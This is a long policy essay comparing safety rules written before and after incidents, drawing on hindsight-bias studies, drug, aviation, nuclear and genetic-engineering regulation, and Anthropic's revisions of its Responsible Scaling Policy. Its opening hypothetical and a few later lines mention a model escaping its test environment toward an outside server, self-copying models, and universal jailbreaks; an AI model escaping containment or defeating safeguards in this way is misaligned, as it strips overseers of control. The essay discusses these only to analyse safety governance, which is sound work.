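AI companies face the same choice in describing a near miss. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment and an engineer happens to notice before it reaches an outside server. The report could say that staff contained the problem, or that the model would have reached the server if the engineer hadn't noticed. Both are true, but the experiments suggest that readers of the second version would be more likely to support a new safeguard.

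Not every near miss should cause alarm. Chance prevented the disaster in these experiments, but if an automatic cut-off had stopped the model as intended, the event would be good evidence that the cut-off works. Reviewers should therefore establish what prevented the harm before deciding how worried to be. Aviation and nuclear power have reporting systems that collect such details.

If people ignore near misses, waiting becomes less attractive. The earlier five-year calculation assumed that a company learns from the first event of any kind. If both the company that waits and the one that acts early learn only from harmful events, the break-even loss falls from about $11.5 billion to about $7.4 billion.

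### How jurors treat companies that analysed a risk

To revise a framework before an incident, staff must write down what might go wrong and how much risk they will accept, and jurors may later see what they wrote. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors might react by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the harm it would prevent.

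In the experiment, a sound analysis showing that the improvement cost more than it was worth did not protect the company, and it tended to increase punitive damages, which are meant to punish and not just to compensate. In principle, such an analysis should protect the company because it shows reasonable care. Companies that placed a higher value on each life they might save received even larger penalties, because participants used that figure as a starting point.

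Viscusi links these results to real verdicts. In one case, a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the death of a child, when they should compare the total cost with the chance of a death across all the vehicles.

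Companies might respond by analysing risks less. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches. This is only one case, and General Motors may have neglected safety for other reasons. But companies do have an incentive to analyse risks less, which supports the worry of Casper and colleagues that AI companies avoid writing dangers down.

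For safety frameworks, this probably discourages clear early rules more than early rules in general. A company could replace "we accept a 1% chance of this harm" with "we consider the risk acceptable", which gives a plaintiff's lawyer less to quote and outsiders less to check. Viscusi would give risk analyses legal protection. This could encourage honest estimates, but overly broad protection would also shelter a company that knowingly accepted too much risk. Requiring every company to publish the same kind of analysis might work better, since no company would stand out for having done one.

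The jurors in Viscusi's experiment were also judging companies that had considered a safety measure and rejected it. The results therefore apply less directly to a company that keeps its if-then commitments than to one that set a threshold, saw a model approach it and released the model without the safeguard.

### Judges and other professionals

Students and jurors don't revise safety frameworks, but experts show some of the same biases. Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier researchers found hindsight bias in surgeons reviewing operations and physicians reviewing diagnoses. Viscusi surveyed almost 100 judges for *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* The judges avoided many of the mistakes that jurors make, but they still overestimated past risks after an accident and made systematic errors about unlikely events with very large losses, a category that includes catastrophic AI risks. In *Jurors,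 Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he found that judges' beliefs about risk were more accurate than those of ordinary citizens, so training or experience may help.

Critics question how far this research applies outside the laboratory. Robert MacCoun's reply to Viscusi, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, argues that simulated trials can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Richard Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises a related argument against juries by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, describing it in the subtitle as a failed case for change.

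The gap between a mock jury and a company's safety committee is even wider. The students in the Duluth experiment worked alone, heard half an hour of evidence and made one decision with nothing at stake. A committee can argue for weeks, call in engineers and correct a bad rule the next year, which might reduce the biases. But its members may be judging their own earlier decisions, while the jurors were judging a stranger's. A manager who admits that a breach was foreseeable may have to take the blame, so managers might insist that nobody could have seen it coming, which is the opposite of what the jurors did when they judged the flood.

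The experiments on hindsight and near misses measured people's estimates, ratings and choices, but not the quality of the rules they would write, so they cannot show whether incidents lead to better or worse frameworks. To test that, researchers could give two groups of experienced safety staff the same technical evidence about a weakness, tell only one group that the weakness had led to a breach, and ask each group to draft a rule. They could then apply both rules to a varied set of later cases and count how many harms each would prevent and how much harmless work each would block.

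## How other industries wrote safety rules before and after disasters

The history of other industries can show how long it takes to adopt a real rule and whether the rule lasts. Experiments can't show this, though they can show how an accident changes people's judgement. American drug, aviation and nuclear regulators made their biggest changes after disasters, while biologists restricted genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone.

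### Drug laws after two disasters

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, worked well as a tablet, and the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid version. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and shipped it around the country in September. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

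*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that a few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

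Officials had known for years that the law was inadequate. A bill to replace it had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. The president signed it in June 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the deaths. Congress also strengthened the bill in response to the disaster by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

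That section mattered in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety and had still not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in Germany, Britain and other countries, but few in the United States, where the company had only given out samples.

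Congress reacted to the news about thalidomide from Europe by passing the Drug Amendments of 1962, which had also begun as a stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mostly about drug prices. The new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. A change more directly relevant to thalidomide was that companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. Under the 1938 law, they could start selling it if the FDA didn't object in time.

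The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and also occurred in other countries. The law did make drug development slower and more expensive. Patients who went without a useful drug are much harder to count than children injured by a harmful one.

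### Air traffic control after the Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. About 18 minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had both position reports, which showed the aircraft at the same altitude and due to cross the same line at the same minute. The rules didn't require the controller to warn anyone.

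There had been many earlier warnings. The United States had 80 mid-air collisions from 1950 to 1955, though none involved two large airliners, according to *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a history of the crash from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War. A committee had recommended a modern navigation system in 1948, but budget cuts and a dispute between civilian and military aviation delayed it. In February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan a better system, so reform was slowly under way when the airliners collided.

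The collision sped it up. Within two months the civilian and military sides had agreed on a shared navigation system, and in August 1957 Congress passed a law to modernise air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Agency, which Curtis had recommended in May 1957, took longer. *Air Law*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, attributes Congress's urgency to several disasters, particularly two crashes between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958. The president asked for the agency that June and signed the law creating it in August.

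Even then, air travel took time to become safer, because an agency can't quickly install radar across a continent. Two airliners collided over New York in December 1960, killing 134 people.

The 1950s are an awkward case for supporters of waiting. Smaller incidents came before the major one, as they would predict, and experts understood what those incidents meant. But the people who controlled funding were not persuaded until the victims were airline passengers.

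### Three Mile Island and the warning at Davis-Besse

The American nuclear industry had a forecast and a near miss before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The near miss happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve, which should open briefly to release pressure and then close, stuck open. Cooling water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in one tank rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean the reactor had plenty of water, and interfered with the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only 9% power, and closing a backup valve after about 20 minutes stopped the leak before it did serious harm.

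At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open, and operators misread the same sign. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This time the leak lasted more than two hours, leaving much of the reactor core out of the water and severely damaged. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have been fine if the operators had not reduced the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

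At least three people had drawn the right lesson from such events. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent an analysis of the problem to both organisations. Neither organisation passed these warnings on to the companies that ran similar plants.

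The plant's owner had also had a near miss. A relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and the company responded by installing an indicator light. The light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. During the accident, the operators trusted the light. The company had responded to the earlier failure, but its fix was too narrow and gave the operators false reassurance.

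A 1974 government study of reactor safety found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about, and could have the same consequences. The NRC still concentrated on large breaks. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, read the study's figures to mean that people should have expected such an accident within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

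Its precautions helped anyway. The reactor was inside a strong containment building designed for a much bigger leak. About 22 million curies of radioactive iodine stayed in the plant's pipes, tanks and buildings, and no more than 17 curies escaped. This supports Karnofsky's argument that general protections can be useful even if the forecast behind them was wrong.

Reform followed quickly. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment to suit its users, although the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Within nine months, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history from NEI, the industry's trade association. The institute reviews how well each owner runs its plants. Owners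 had a selfish reason to check on one another, because a meltdown at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

The GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, reports that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies investigators found but had considered most of them unimportant. The industry therefore failed at both methods before 1979. It had a good forecast and a clear near miss, but nobody was responsible for turning either into instructions for operators.

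### Genetic engineering before any accident

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford University to object to an experiment. Berg's group planned to combine bacterial genes with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the combined genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy over recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms, to this call.

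In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975 about 150 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, which it issued in June 1976.

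Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains that the guidelines assigned each kind of experiment one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required bacteria that researchers had altered so that they would probably die outside the laboratory, and a few experiments were banned altogether. Much like an AI safety framework, the guidelines listed dangerous activities and set safeguards for each.

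The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines also clearly needed revision within six months, as Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Molecular biologists had written them with too little help from experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it dangerous.

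But looser guidelines did not take effect until 2 January 1979, eighteen months after the workshop. The NIH had promised frequent revisions in the 1976 version without saying how it would make them, so opponents could attack the procedure behind any change. The NIH held hearings, answered 170 letters and prepared an environmental impact assessment. It also had to fight lawsuits, including one that tried to stop an experiment designed to measure the risk and so help determine how much precaution was necessary.

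The 1979 version of the NIH guidelines exempted the safest experiments, relaxed containment for many others and let anyone propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public. The agency then revised the guidelines about every three months until August 1982. It mostly loosened them, relying partly on experiments it had funded to assess the risks. By 1983 scientists had done this kind of research for more than ten years, and Talbot reported that no hazard had been demonstrated.

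The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the lack of a clear process for revision probably did more damage than the strictness of the first version. Such a delay matters in medical research, but it was modest for guarding against a danger that nobody at the time could estimate.

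Fredrickson writes that the Americans produced an extensive code for this science, while the British set minimum rules and let them develop like case law. Scientists in both countries saw the same reassuring evidence, and Walters recalls that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. Whether anyone had the authority to change the rules promptly may have mattered more than the choice between a code and case law.

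AI companies can already change their frameworks promptly, so they are more likely to loosen a rule before anyone outside has examined the reasons than to revise it too slowly. The NIH's later procedure, with public notice, an open meeting and a decision every few months, was quick but still gave critics a chance to object.

### How long each response took

The table compares the time before harm, when people had a warning or a plan, with the time after it.

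| Case | Warning or plan | Harm | Main response | Warning to harm | Harm to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | Replacement bill, 1933 | Autumn 1937 | Safety law, June 1938 | 4 years | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Senate hearings, late 1959 | News reaches US public, July 1962 | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 2½ years | 3 months |
| Grand Canyon | Committee report, 1948 | June 1956 | New agency, August 1958 | 8 years | 26 months |
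| Three Mile Island | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | March 1979 | Owners' institute, by December 1979 | 18 months | 9 months |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack's call, June 1971 | None | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | – | – |

In the four cases with a disaster, the response came much faster after the harm than before it. The DNA guidelines took five years from the first warning, which is no faster than the stalled drug bill. The biologists were safer while they worked out the rules because they had agreed to pause the most worrying experiments. An AI company that delays a release until its safeguards are ready does much the same.

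I would not read much into the exact intervals, because someone could choose an earlier warning or a later response in each case.

### Reporting near misses in aviation

Aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to *CALLBACK*, the safety bulletin of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The airline was United, which had recently begun encouraging its staff to report anonymously, according to an older issue of the bulletin.

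United had told the FAA that the wording of approach instructions confused some of its crews. The FAA did not know what to do with the information, according to an article by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

In 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme and received no reports in six months. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, and their union said someone else would have to receive the reports. NASA took over in 1976 because it had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone. The FAA itself recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

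A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report describing what went wrong. Analysts there read it, call the sender if they need more detail, and then remove anything that would identify the sender. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, such as an airport with a confusing sign. The other reports go into a database that researchers can search. In return, the FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

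NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports therefore contain nothing urgent, but occasionally one lets an airport or manufacturer fix a fault that might have caused a crash. NASA's analysts were not on the flight, so they also have less reason to feel reassured by a lucky escape, the way people in the near-miss experiments often did.

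Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people kept quiet. They also can't force anyone to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, later found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times from late 2021 to the end of 2024. The records already existed, but nobody with authority over the routes had acted on them.

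Before the collision, the NTSB had also urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In the board's simulation, this equipment would have first warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. In February 2026 the board was still telling Congress that a proposed law would not fully carry out its recommendations.

A similar system for AI would have to solve two further problems. NASA can hide who sent a report because thousands of pilots fly the same approaches, but so few companies make the most capable models that readers could easily guess which one had lost control of a hacking test. An AI company that files a report might also give away technical secrets or help someone sue it, while pilots have little to lose if another airline learns from their mistake. The neutral recipient and the protection from punishment look easier to copy than the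 anonymity.

### Whether crises produce bad rules

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that legislators write poor financial laws after a crisis. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Congress finished it about a month after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, with almost no opposition.

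Romano compared several of the law's requirements with existing research. For instance, the law stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, but most studies had found no sign that such services made audits worse. She concluded that Congress had adopted ideas that supporters had promoted for years, without asking whether they would have prevented the frauds. Such laws are also hard to repeal, so in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) she proposed that they expire after a few years unless legislators review them and vote to keep them.

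John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that crisis laws are imperfect but thinks the alternative is usually no law at all. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), about the American banking law of 2010, he argues that millions of investors each lose too little from weak rules to organise, while a few banks gain a lot and can pay for lobbyists. Only a crisis makes enough voters angry to overcome this advantage. Once the anger fades, the banks lobby regulators to soften the details, so regulation rises and falls in a cycle. On this view, Romano's expiry dates would give the banks a second chance to weaken the law when voters were no longer paying attention.

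The drug and aviation cases partly support both Romano and Coffee. Romano is right that legislators adopt whatever proposals are already available, as they did in 1962 when they responded to a safety scandal with a rule about whether drugs work. Coffee is right that the plans had been making no progress. The results of a crisis depended a good deal on the quality of the plans available. In 1956 Curtis was already working on a serious proposal for air traffic control, and Congress later adopted much of it.

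An AI company could use this to combine the two approaches. Its staff could draft and test stricter clauses before any incident, without yet having to persuade the company's leaders to adopt them. If an incident then made the leaders willing to act, the staff could offer tested clauses instead of a rule written in a week. The clauses would still have to fit what had gone wrong, or the company would repeat the mistake Romano describes.

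Her expiry dates seem riskier for a company's framework than for a law. A legislature has to debate an expiring law in public, but a company can let a safeguard lapse without anyone outside noticing. The company could instead set a fixed date for a published review and keep the safeguard in force unless it explains why it no longer needs it. That would meet much of her concern and some of Coffee's.

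Not every crisis leads to stricter rules. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, compares how governments in several countries responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Responses varied widely, even to the same event. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, while France and the United States reviewed safety and kept theirs running. All three had the same information about what had failed, so the accident alone cannot explain their responses, which also depended on existing institutions and politics. The book pays particular attention to who investigates a crisis, because a permanent body like the US National Transportation Safety Board can start at once and has less need to find somebody to blame.

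### How long attention lasts

Flood insurance purchases show how people respond to a disaster and then lose interest. The economist Justin Gallagher studied these purchases across the United States in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014). In communities hit by a large flood, the number of policies rose by about 9% in the following year, then declined steadily until the effect was gone after roughly nine years. The risk of another flood had changed little in that time.

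People in nearby communities that had not flooded but had the same local television stations also bought more insurance, at about a third of the rate of those in flooded communities. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted a model in which people learn sensibly from a flood but forget older ones, or never knew about them.

If AI companies behave like these households, an incident at one company will have a much weaker effect on the others, and even the company responsible will relax within a few years. The comparison is loose, because companies have lawyers and written records that a household may lack. Still, staff leave, and their replacements may not know why a tiresome safeguard exists.

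A law stays in force after people forget the disaster that prompted it. The 1938 drug law stopped thalidomide more than twenty years after the elixir deaths, when few people were still thinking about them. Flood insurance, by contrast, depends on households choosing to renew it every year, and many drop it. A voluntary framework falls between the two, since a safeguard stays in the text until the company decides to remove it.

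### How often precaution proves needless

Critics of the precautionary principle often say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged cases from the literature and interviews with experts. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, presents the results. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence", that the regulated activity did not pose it.

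Four of the 88 cases were false alarms that officials had acted on. American officials planted extra corn in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, held back the use of radiation to kill germs in food, and tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares that regulators had never acted on, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, and rules that created new risks.

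So false alarms seem to be rarer than critics suggest, but 4 out of 88 is not the share of precautionary rules that prove needless, because the researchers started from a list of complaints rather than a sample of all such rules. The undecided cases may also turn out either way. If only the four false alarms and the 29 or so real risks are counted, the share of false alarms rises from about 5% to 12%. The strict definition of a false alarm also excludes very expensive rules against real but tiny risks, although these may be just as wasteful.

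The swine flu case shows that acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the deadly flu of 1918 infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. Previous new strains had caused major epidemics. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate 200 million people. A pandemic in 1957 had cost about $7 billion, so on those figures alone, a perfect vaccine would have been worth buying if the chance of a similar pandemic was at least 2%. The epidemic never came, and the programme vaccinated 40 million people and caused some deaths.

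A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, a more cautious plan that was close to an if-then commitment. The committee never properly discussed it, and some accounts say senior officials had dismissed it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Their worry was reasonable, since only about half of the doses produced for the 1957 pandemic were used. A trigger is useful only if the safeguard can be in place before the danger arrives, so it would also fail if AI models improved faster than a company could build protections.

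For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 they had compiled. They judged how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each one from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average over the whole period, despite the common belief that Europe is cautious and America waits for harm. There was a modest shift toward greater European caution after about 1990, but for most risks the relative strictness did not change.

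This result shows that famous examples, including the ones above, can be misleading. Europe looks more cautious if we compare only genetically modified food, and less cautious if we compare only thalidomide. The study did not measure whether the stricter rules saved lives, so it can't settle which approach works better.

### Disasters that leave no record

The history of regulation is also biased because a rule that prevents a disaster leaves nothing to study. Suppose 200 new technologies each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if unregulated. Governments write early rules for half of them, and these rules prevent three-quarters of the disasters that would have happened. On average, the unregulated half has 20 disasters and the regulated half has 5.

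A historian could count those 25 disasters and describe the laws that followed. But 95 of the regulated technologies would have caused no trouble, 15 because the rule prevented a disaster and 80 because they were never going to cause one. All 95 rules would look unnecessary from the outside, so critics could call every one a false alarm, though supporters could also claim every one as a success.

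Thalidomide is a rare exception because other countries sold the drug while an American reviewer held it back, which showed what the rule had prevented. The DNA guidelines allow a weaker test of the same kind. Scientists later did far more experiments under looser rules and still found no harm, which suggests that the strictest precautions of 1976 were unnecessary for most of that research. This evidence exists only because the NIH could relax the rules step by step and watch the results. Regulators can sometimes test other precautions this way, but not if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

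## How Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains most of the eight revisions without mentioning an incident. Anthropic has usually revised the policy because its rules were hard to apply or it expected conditions to change. The biggest revision, in February 2026, loosened the policy to prepare for a race that Anthropic admitted might not happen.

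Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. A secondary source dates version 2.2 to October 2026, but the changelog dates it to May 2025. For late October and early November 2026, Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists new models and preparations for selling shares, but no new version of the policy. This is weak evidence that version 3.4 is still the latest, since Anthropic might not announce a minor version.

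| Version | Took effect | Stated prompt | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Compliance lapses and a year's experience | Neither | Mixed: a new threshold for AI research, but less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Arguments about future abilities | Anticipatory | Mixed: a new weapons threshold, but a promise to plan tests early dropped |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Argument about who might steal a model | Anticipatory | Loosened security |
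| 3.0 | February 2026 | Forecast of a race, ambiguous tests, political climate | Anticipatory | Loosened future safeguards, tightened reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Unclear wording | Neither | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None given | Unclear | Tightened oversight |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Argument about weapons | Anticipatory | Hard to tell |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Unclear wording and company growth | Neither | Mixed: redactions disclosed, but fewer staff see full reports |

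The table gives Anthropic's account of what prompted each revision, which outsiders can only partly check. As of May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the most. Readers have to find the important changes in those two versions themselves, though the old versions are still available and a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

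### What the first version achieved

Anthropic wrote the policy to deal with dangers that did not exist yet. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that its models in 2023 did little more than answer questions in a chat window. The company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what stronger models could do.

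Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a successful example of writing safety rules before an incident. It mainly concerns people with modest resources and expertise who want to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 without waiting for an attack. By then it could no longer make a strong case that the models were safe, although its tests had not proved that they were dangerous. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

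### How a missed deadline became a longer one

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version and found four lapses:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step.
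- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to leave the sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, that the policy called for between current models and a dangerous threshold.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better, but it also relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet. Version 2.0 extended the three-month interval to six months, and it removed the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence.

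Doubling the interval between evaluations from three months to six is a large response to a three-day delay. Anthropic explained that the short interval had made staff test often when they should have been improving the tests, and that the extra days had produced better evaluations. This is plausible, and two thorough evaluations a year may reveal more than four rushed ones. But hiring more testers could also have fixed the problem, and Anthropic alone decided whether the company or the rule was at fault.

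Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was well short of each threshold. But a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger further testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

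The changelog omits one important change. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that version 2.0 made this exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The new exception was in a footnote, and many people went on thinking that Anthropic's promises were unconditional.

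### A security standard narrowed just before use

In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also replaced its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards.

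Six weeks later, version 2.2 changed a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 a few days later.

Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought people were more likely to get this access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought guarding against them would hardly change the risk.

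The argument may be right, although a single thief could pass a model to many other people. The timing is the larger problem. Anthropic made the standard easier to meet by narrowing it just before it had to comply. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion a year earlier, with no model waiting. A company that thinks a requirement is unnecessary would be more convincing if it said so before the requirement became hard to meet.

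### Version 3.0 and the race that had not arisen

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time, but Version 3.0 removed the commitment.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, are only recommendations for the industry.

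Anthropic gave several reasons for revising the policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Quick tests could not settle whether its models would help anyone build a biological weapon, and a long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest level of model security as "currently not possible".

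Anthropic's main argument for the revision was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic used a forecast about its competitors to justify weaker rules, whereas people who want companies to write rules before incidents happen usually expect forecasts of danger to produce stricter ones. A company can easily make forecasts like Anthropic's, and it has a commercial interest in believing them.

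An exception in version 2.0 of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a competitor was about to pass a threshold without them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

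The change in wording matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a very capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors are safer than it is. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Uncertainty about competitors therefore no longer keeps the strong safeguards in place, as it did under the old wording.

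### The defence of version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a 2026 post. He called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. He argued largely from experience, saying that the early thresholds had proved hard to apply and that even ASL-3 had taken a great deal of work. This is at least consistent with his 2024 warning that early tests and safeguards might age badly.

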